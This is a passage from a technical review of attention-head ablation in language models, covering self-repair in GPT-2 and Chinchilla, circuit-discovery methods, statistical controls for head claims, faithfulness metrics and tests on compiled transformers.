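It is +4 in the first row, −4 in the second, and 0 for heads that contribute independently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* extends the formula to larger sets of heads. There are soon too many interactions to measure them all, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### Self-repair

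In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers come close to the first row of the table. On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each head alone.

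Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It replaced the output of one whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. Some of this came from attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less.

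Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so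 removing the head improved the prediction.

#### Two routes that involve no backup

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size S. A head that favours the right token usually writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides everything else by a smaller number S′, which raises the remaining logits:

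change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling has restored almost 0.3 logits without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S exceeded S′ on 91% of the tokens they examined with resample ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

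Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the other 0.7 looks like repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most active such neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

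With anti-erasure, no other component replaces the head. After the neuron's response, the head raised the logit by only 0.3, so ablation measures its total effect correctly and direct logit attribution overstates it. With a backup head, the ablation effect is small even though the model was using the removed head to perform a step.

Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can often still find circuits, because they only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can identify them even when self-repair reduces their measured effect. They also report informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. The argument is weaker for the name movers, since the model kept 89% of its logit difference after losing all three.

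#### Whether backups switch on or respond all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for a removed component respond to it all the time, in proportion to the strength of its signal, although the word "backup" suggests a head that does nothing until another one fails. They express the signal's strength as a number λ, which is 1 when the component has its normal value, −1 when it has its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between.

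The standard methods can be placed on this scale using the head from the ablation example, which writes 4 for "yes" and 2 for "no". Mean ablation replaces its output with 3, which is λ = 0. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which on a "yes" prompt is λ = −3, well past the opposite answer at λ = −1. On a "no" prompt, 0 is λ = +3, so zero ablation makes the signal for "no" three times as strong instead of removing it.

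For a later component r, Ahmad and colleagues propose a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what r contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, r contributes more to the answer as the signal weakens. They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. The units tested were mostly single neurons and other units smaller than a head. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

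This makes a sudden switch unlikely for those heads, though other smooth curves could also fit. The other three tested heads did not follow the line. The mix of positive and negative slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected units that write words related to truth or falsity. Their account does fit the data on the name movers, where the backups already contributed 0.57 before any name mover was removed and contributed more with each removal.

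They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures come from different interventions. Removing a component usually shrinks the residual stream, but giving it its value from the opposite prompt doesn't necessarily do so.

### Finding the backups of a known set

If a researcher already knows the main heads, there is a cheap way to look for their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes these steps:

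1. Record the model's logits with the main heads in place, and again with them removed.
2. For each other head, measure the effect of removing it in both conditions.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect grows once the main heads are gone.

GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so the search takes 2 + 2 × 141 = 284 evaluations. The method ranked a documented backup above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.603 for zero ablation of one head at a time in the intact model. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage, the probability was 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

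The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to carry more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit completed it better than adding random heads, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also can't be used until someone has found the main heads.

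### Pruning edge by edge

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the whole model and cuts connections one at a time:

1. Choose clean prompts, corrupted counterparts and a threshold.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each connection into a component, replace what passes along it with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than the threshold, leave the connection cut. Otherwise restore it.
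4. When every connection has had its turn, keep what remains as the circuit.

This takes roughly one evaluation per connection, or up to about 32,000 for GPT-2 small, although the search can skip connections into components it has already cut off.

Because earlier cuts stay in place, ACDC measures some interactions that single ablations miss. In the example where either head is enough, cutting A changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Cutting B then causes a drop of 4 logits, so ACDC keeps B. The resulting circuit works, but it leaves out a head that could have done the same job. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since the first cut has no effect. When the model needs both heads, ACDC keeps both.

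In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed combining two methods, corrupting parts of a clean run and restoring parts of a corrupted one, because each finds heads that the other misses.

### Learning a gate for every head

Voita and colleagues pruned heads with learned gates while the rest of the model continued to train. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, freeze the model and train only the gates. Each head has one gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The method works as follows:

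1. Adjust all the gates together by gradient descent, so that the model assigns the highest possible probability to the correct text.
2. Continue from there with a small pressure that pushes every gate towards 1, and call the result G⁺.
3. Return to the gates from step 1, continue with a small pressure towards 0, and call the result G⁻.

The pressure is weak enough that it should decide only the gates that make little difference to the task. Comparing the two results gives each head a role:

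| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps the task | near 1 | near 1 | G⁻ |
| Interfering: harms the task | near 0 | near 0 | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: makes little difference | near 1 | near 0 | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.2 scores 0.2 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.72 for irrelevance. Training the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The task can be any collection of prompts with correct continuations, and the prompts don't need matched corrupted versions. But a closed gate amounts to zero ablation, so a head that only supplies a constant the model needs can also count as facilitating.

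Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each analysis ten times from different random seeds. On average, 26% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation on syntax problems, 27% on common-sense questions and 53% on mathematics. The individual heads changed from run to run. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one |
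|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Interchangeable heads would produce this pattern. If heads A and B can replace each other, only one of them has to stay open when the gates are pushed towards 0, so A would be facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others.

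Noise in the training of the gates could also make the runs differ, but the selection of heads is far from random. If each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating in at least one of the ten runs, and almost none in all ten. For syntax, the actual share that was facilitating at least once is about 70% in all four models. For mathematics, a sizeable group of heads was facilitating in every run.

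### Removing random groups

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* looks for the few heads that a skill depends on most, without testing any head alone. Compressed sensing is a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. Applied to heads, it has four steps:

1. Draw random groups that each contain 1% to 5% of the heads, so that every head appears about equally often.
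2. Set each group to zero in turn and measure the model's accuracy on about 100 problems.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from the heads that were missing. A penalty (the Lasso) pushes most of the coefficients to zero.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

In symbols, the accuracy y with group i removed is

y_i = baseline + Σ_j Φ_ij · x_j + error

where Φ_ij is 1 if group i contains head j and 0 otherwise, and x_j is the effect of removing head j. The study compares this with a greedy search, which removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again, and repeats until it has five. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that takes about 5,120 evaluations. A cheaper version tests every head once and takes the top five. The table gives the loss in performance after removing the five heads, with the number of evaluations in brackets:

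| Search | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, testing again after each removal | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
| Every head once | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Random groups | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 85.4 (200) | 34.5 (100) |

On mathematics and programming, testing random groups of heads did about as well as testing every head once. It did much better on swearing and worse on rhyming. The mathematics result came from a better than average run, and the average over three repeats was 40.6 points. In the six Llama and Qwen models tested, removing five heads lowered GSM8K scores by 22.8 to 60.5 points, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points.

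The evaluation counts don't include the evaluations needed to choose the number and size of the groups. The study recommends trying three values of each. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once, so the method saves many evaluations only when someone already knows which settings work.

#### The assumption that effects add up

The linear model treats interactions between heads as error. The study defends this on the grounds that the selected heads do matter, but its results show that the assumption is imperfect. Removing the top mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B one after another lowered the score by a further 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the ranking were right and the effects simply added up, no removal would lower the score by more than the one before it. The gap between the two greedy searches is also evidence of interaction, because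 testing again after each removal can reveal heads that matter only once others are gone.

Interchangeable heads are especially hard to find. If each group contains 2% of the heads, two given heads are removed together in only about 0.04% of groups. A search with 100 groups would almost certainly never remove both, so neither would appear to matter. Each head is also removed in only about two of the 100 groups, which makes the individual estimates noisy. With 100 groups, the top five included on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested one by one. With 300 groups, they included about half. The study's explanation is that two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the effect and the others matter too little to rank reliably. But with 100 groups, the two methods agreed on only half the heads even for the top two.

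ProxySPEX, a related method, does estimate interactions between heads. Removing the five heads it selected lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for random groups. But the search was limited to 500 evaluations and three of the model's 32 layers. Its developers had used 5,000 evaluations for a search of that size, so this result is weak evidence that interactions don't matter.

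The five heads are necessary for the skill, but they are not sufficient, because the model performed poorly when the experimenters kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others. They are therefore not a circuit in the sense Wang and colleagues used. By contrast, the sets that Nam and colleagues describe are sufficient but may contain heads that others could replace.

### When several sets are enough

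If heads A and B can each do a task alone, then A, B, and the two together are all sufficient for it. A researcher who finds one of these circuits hasn't shown that it is the only one. Neither faithfulness nor size is a reason to choose one single-head circuit over the other, since both do the task and both are the same size.

If adding a head never makes performance worse, single ablations identify the heads that belong to every sufficient set. When removing a head breaks the task, no combination of the remaining heads is enough, so every sufficient set must include that head. A head that can be removed without harm is missing from at least one sufficient set. The sufficient sets may have no head in common, as with A and B, and then no head matters individually. Interfering heads complicate this, because adding one can make a sufficient set fail.

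How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the use. Disabling a skill requires breaking every sufficient set, and removing the three name movers shows how little breaking one may achieve. To predict the model's behaviour, we may need only one set, provided its predictions hold in cases that the search did not use. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five heads selected on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Earlier work gives a reason to expect this, since it found that head 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and head 15.13 to the second. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) goes beyond explaining models and uses the same gates and three roles to choose heads for correcting overconfident errors.

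Nam and colleagues tested whether a set of gates would have the same effect on a task it had not been trained on. They trained the gates on five word tasks, such as giving antonyms, so that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could no longer work out a task from examples but could still follow a written instruction. They then applied the gates to a sixth task, and repeated this with each task held out in turn. Accuracy from examples fell to zero on every held-out task. The gates preserved accuracy from instructions less reliably. It held up well on three of the six tasks, but fell from 98% to 21% for turning singular nouns into plurals.

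## Controls that separate a head's role from general damage

Removing attention heads usually makes a model worse at something, so ranking heads by damage always puts some at the top. Those heads may carry out the task, or the model may need them for almost any text, or the code may have removed the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines these possibilities in GPT-2 small. The paper is an unreviewed preprint about one small task, but its checks apply to any ablation study.

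Huang's prompts consist of four common English words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "fox lamp rain door. fox lamp rain". The model should continue with "door". Huang generated 200 of these prompts, using half to choose heads and the other half to measure their effects. Huang also used 200 prompts that added two numbers between 1 and 20, only for comparison. For each of the 144 heads, Huang set the output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, in nats. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

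### Zeroing a slice in the wrong place

In GPT-2 small, each attention layer joins the 64 numbers from each of its 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers, which W_O turns into another vector of the same length. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's 64 numbers before W_O. While auditing existing code, Huang found that it zeroed 64 numbers after W_O instead. Because both vectors have the same length, the program runs without an error.

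After W_O, however, every coordinate contains contributions from all the heads. Take a layer with two heads and an output of only two coordinates:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 writes | 2 | 2 |
| Head 1 writes | 1 | −1 |
| Output of the layer | 3 | 1 |
| Output with head 0 removed | 1 | −1 |
| Output with the first coordinate zeroed | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing the first coordinate leaves half of head 0's contribution in place and deletes part of head 1's.

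On the copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Two random lists of five heads out of 144 would also share none about 84% of the time. The faulty method was therefore about as useful as picking heads at random. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001.

More data would probably not expose this mistake, because zeroing the same 64 coordinates also has a repeatable effect. Huang's code tests for it by confirming that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers before W_O, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

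### Accuracy near 0% and near 100%

Huang ranked heads by log-probability because accuracy can miss a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the additions. Its accuracy on addition couldn't fall, and its accuracy on copying would fall only if removing a head made another word more probable than the right one. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. If removing a head lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats, that probability would fall to about 29%, but the right word could still be the most probable one on every prompt.

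Log-probability can still change when accuracy is stuck at 0%, but the change is hard to interpret. The right sums had an average log-probability of −7.44, or a probability of about 0.06%. Since GPT-2 small can't do these additions, a change in their log-probability can't be a loss of arithmetic ability. It may only reflect how much probability the model gives to numbers in general.

The continuous score can also make a head look more specific to a task than accuracy does. In Quirke's study of three larger models, removing head 23.12 in Qwen lowered the log-probability of answers by 0.258 on arithmetic and by clearly less on other kinds of problem. But the share of correct answers lost was 9.2% for arithmetic and up to 10.0% for other problems, mostly clock times. By that measure, the head was not specific to arithmetic. When accuracy is well away from 0% and 100%, it makes sense to report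 both measures.

### Held-out prompts and 1,000 matched draws

The five most damaging heads out of 144 are partly there by luck, so measuring them again on the same prompts would overstate their effect. On the held-out half, removing one of Huang's five heads cost 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers:

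| Five heads | Average effect on held-out copying prompts | Middle 90% of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | |
| Drawn from all 144 heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Drawn from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Three of the selected heads are in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. Each layer-matched draw therefore takes three of the nine other heads in layer 0 and one of the eleven others in each of the other two layers. Drawing a replacement for each head separately could pick the same head three times or put a selected head in the control group.

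If k of B draws do at least as much damage as the selected set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). None of the 1,000 draws did that much damage in either comparison, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Huang averaged single-head effects that were already available, so the draws needed no extra model runs. Nobody removed the five heads together, so the result doesn't include any interactions between them.

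This comparison is easier to pass than the p-value suggests. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five heads on one half were bound to rank near the top on the other and beat almost any random set. A stable ranking by damage to ordinary text would probably have passed too. The result is good evidence that the effect is repeatable, but little evidence about whether the heads have anything to do with copying.

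### Whether the effect is specific to copying

Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies that removing these heads also hurt addition by 0.273 nats, two thirds of the damage to copying. For random sets of heads, the middle 90% of the differences ran from −0.130 to 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078.

Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the selected heads still had a larger effect than both kinds of random set (p = 0.001 each), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 and its p-value rose to 0.274. The result was much clearer in DistilGPT2, where disabling the five selected heads hurt copying by 0.586 nats and addition by only about 0.094 (p = 0.001). The test can therefore detect specific heads, which makes its failure in GPT-2 small more informative.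 The test is still weak because neither model could do the only comparison task.

The five heads in GPT-2 small were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. They do not include 5.5 and 6.9, the induction heads that Wang and colleagues found. The list therefore omits the best-known mechanism for the task, even though the task was modelled on induction and the effect was repeatable. Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction.

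There are at least three possible reasons. Huang used only zero ablation, which can overstate the importance of heads that supply a constant, and every later layer builds on what layers 0 and 1 write. GPT-2 small also has several induction heads, so removing one may have little effect, although Rushing and Nanda reported informally that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Or the task may not require induction, because the missing word is always four tokens back and is the only one of the four words that has occurred just once. The IOI circuit similarly picks the name that is not repeated, and head 0.10 is one of its less certain duplicate-token heads. Mean-ablating heads 5.5 and 6.9 together while varying the gap between the two copies would help separate these explanations.

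### Choosing the control heads

When controls are matched only by layer, the selected heads may simply write larger vectors than their neighbours. *ObserverBench* (2026), another unreviewed preprint, uses closer matches. It ranks 784 heads by attention, ablates only the top 32 on separate prompts, and keeps eight. Each of the eight is paired with a control head from the same layer that shares its keys and values and has a similar attention score and output size. The matching does not use the effect of removing the control heads, because that would bias the comparison. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing the controls, and zero and mean ablation gave the same order.

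The number of control sets matters too. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, also an unreviewed preprint, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 ways of selecting 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen picture in a grid of four and measured how far this moved the answer. The 12 selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. With only one random set as the control, as in two earlier papers, the selected heads could have looked excellent or useless depending on which random set was drawn. With 20 random sets for each selection method, none of the 12 methods did significantly better than chance.

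Testing several hypotheses requires more control sets. With 20 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Correcting for 12 tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so even a result that beat every control set would not be significant. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 sets for their two most promising methods, which lowers the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

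Those two methods did well in a different test, which blocked the heads' attention to the image. Blocking it lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more than it did with an unrelated image, while the difference for random sets was about zero. Kadir and Sonntag also built sets likely to cause general damage, such as whole layers, attention sinks, and random sets of up to 400 heads. None scored above 0.025. This control is stricter than a comparison with random sets of equal size, and Huang's heads in layers 0 and 1 have not been tested against it.

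### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Even a specific effect doesn't establish which step a head performs, as Quirke's clock-time example showed. The full study, an unreviewed preprint, tests instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on five kinds of problem and a set of factual questions, with 25 prompts each. Quirke ranked heads by how much removing them damaged one kind of problem, minus the largest damage to any other kind. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, this ranking identified five heads whose removal had a clearly selective effect. In two others the damage was broader, and in the remaining three it was not selective.

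Quirke then applied the same tests as in the clock-time example: a probe, restoring a head's output, and copying it into a prompt that asked for the opposite operation. Four heads show how far the results can diverge:

| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparing numbers | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
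| Llama, odd, even or prime | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, ordering dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

If these heads held a reusable instruction, copying their output should have raised the last number substantially. Quirke reports eight such heads or sets of heads where restoring the output over the prompt worked, but none transferred the operation cleanly.

Where copying had an effect, Quirke again compared it with copying from a prompt with the same operation. For head 8.1 in Mistral, copying from a prompt with the opposite comparison moved the score towards the other answer by 0.236, but copying from one with the same comparison moved it further, by 0.279. A second control copies from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation. A third inserts the prompt's own output, which should change nothing unless the code is faulty.

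In a control, probes on random heads from the same layers distinguished the kinds of problem at least as well as probes on the selected heads did. Information about the kind of problem was therefore common in those layers, so finding it in a selected head is no evidence that the head is special.

The failed transfers are only weak evidence that the heads hold no instruction, because even Quirke's known task vector had no effect against an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

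### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how the experimenter disables everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit scored 87% in the original test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small variations and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

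| Change to the original test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | higher |
| Use one other prompt's values instead of an average | lower |
| Ablate outside heads only, ignoring which token positions the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more sentences | higher |
| Test only sentences that name the repeated person first | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

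The circuit's description specifies both connections and token positions, so a test that accounts for both should suit it best. That test gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The last row of the table follows from arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so the circuit scores 100% when the averages are compared. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 200% and 80%, which average 140%. In the IOI data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while being too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

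Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, one that completes argument names in Python docstrings and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays. In the sports task, replacing all of Pythia-2.8B's internal values with averages reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance among three sports. Using values from a prompt about another athlete reduced it to 0%, because those values supplied a wrong sport, so a score near zero means different things under the two methods.

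The choice of ablation arguably helps define the task. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that method, but not when values are swapped in from another prompt, because the positions stay the same. Earlier work tested three search algorithms that used swapped values against the zero-ablation circuit and found them imperfect. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit defined by swapped values.

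### Testing circuits against random circuits

A faithfulness score is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into a set of statistical tests. Three of them compare a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
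- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate what an irrelevant connection does, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its connections, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The four that researchers had found in trained models did worse:

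| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, two-layer model | 3% | fails | passes | passes |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 24% | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 7% | fails | fails | fails |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 10% | fails | fails | unclear |

The docstring circuit passes minimality in the main text, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections stand out from the random ones. For equivalence and independence, a circuit passes when the test finds no significant deviation, so it is more likely to pass when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real deviation. There is reason for caution about the induction circuit's pass because its dataset has only 40 sequences.

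Two less strict tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. But about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

The other test checks whether disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size. Three of the four circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and all four passed when they were drawn from outside the circuit. But for IOI and greater-than, disabling the entire model did less damage than disabling the circuit alone when the replacement values came from an altered prompt. This didn't happen with zero ablation. One likely reason is that replacing everything gives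 the model's normal answer to the altered prompt, while replacing only part of the model mixes values from two prompts. The amount of damage is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality when the replacement values come from an altered prompt.

### A checklist for head and circuit claims

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the code changes only the chosen head's numbers, before W_O | Removing a mixture of all heads under one head's name |
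| Report the intact model's accuracy, and score with log-probability or logit difference as well | Missing an effect because accuracy is near 0% or 100% |
| Choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another | Counting luck in the selection as an effect |
| Compare with many random sets from the same layers, and more when testing several hypotheses | Mistaking one unusual control for a baseline |
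| Match controls on output size, and include sets built to cause general damage | Crediting a role to heads that merely write strongly |
| Measure the same heads on other tasks that the model can do | Mistaking general damage for a task-specific role |
| Repeat with mean or resample ablation | Measuring the harm done by an unnatural zero |
| Check whether the search finds heads already known to do the task | Trusting a method that misses the mechanism |
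| Run probes on random heads from the same layers | Treating widely available information as special to one head |
| When copying outputs between prompts, add sources with the same operation and with the same answer | Mistaking general context for a transferred operation |
| Report a circuit's score under several ablations and its spread across prompts | Crediting the circuit with a score that comes from the method or from averaging |
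| Compare the circuit with random circuits, and try removing its connections | Accepting a circuit that is no better than chance or has parts it doesn't need |

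## Testing methods where the answer is known: simulated attention and small models

No one knows for certain which heads in GPT-2 small carry out a given task, so when a method leaves out a head from the accepted IOI circuit, either the method or the accepted circuit may be wrong. Researchers therefore also test their methods on systems for which they decided the answer beforehand. The simplest are attention patterns generated from a formula. Others are transformers compiled from a program, transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit, and small models trained on a task simple enough to work out by hand.

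### A planted induction head

As a hypothetical example, suppose someone tests the prefix-matching score on simulated attention. They write attention patterns for 12 heads over 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Eleven heads spread their attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, so each scores about 0.014. In the twelfth, each token in the second copy puts 0.9 of its attention on the token that followed its previous occurrence. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector finds only the twelfth head.

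The result is circular, because the planted pattern is the detector's own template. The score averages the attention at one particular position, and that is where the person put 0.9. Any threshold between 0.014 and 0.9 would have done equally well, so the test can't help anyone choose one. Changing one thing at a time shows how little the perfect result covers:

| Change to the simulation | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.1 |
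|---|---|---|
| A head puts 0.9 on the token 49 places back, whatever the tokens are | 0.9 | false alarm |
| A head has the planted pattern, but its OV circuit writes nothing | 0.9 | false alarm |
| Eleven heads share the work, each with 0.08 on the right token | 0.08 each | misses all eleven |
| A head attends to what followed a related word, but ignores exact repeats | about 0.014 | missed |

The eleven heads that split the task put a total attention of 0.88 on the right token. If they all had the planted head's OV circuit, their combined output would be almost as large as the planted head's. Random tokens contain no related words, so the head that responds to related words attends evenly. A head that responded to both related words and exact repeats would score highly, but the score would measure only its response to repeats.

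These results follow from the formula and can be worked out without a computer, but running the simulation is still useful for checking code. For example, if the program read the attention one position away from the right one, the planted head would score about 0.001 instead of 0.9.

A simulation can also give error rates, but only for the kind of noise built into it. If the other heads spread their attention at random, with a fresh draw at every position, each score is an average of 49 independent draws. These scores have a mean of 0.014 and a standard deviation of about 0.002, so they will practically never reach 0.1. If each head instead draws a random preference for each distance once and keeps it throughout the sequence, its score depends mostly on the draw for 49 places back, and roughly one head in 2,000 exceeds 0.1. With 1,000 heads, the chance of at least one false alarm is about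 40%. Trained heads are more like the second case, because a head that favours recent tokens usually does so at every position.

Simulated attention cannot show whether a trained model contains induction heads, what scores those heads get, or whether they affect its predictions. Finding out requires running the model.

### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP. A "select" operation, which specifies which positions to read from, becomes a head's QK circuit, and an "aggregate" operation, which averages the values at those positions, becomes its OV circuit.

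One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP: is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the answer to "is this token x?", and one holds the fraction. Two further layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers. Because the model was compiled from a program, anyone who searches it for the head that does the averaging can check the result against that program.

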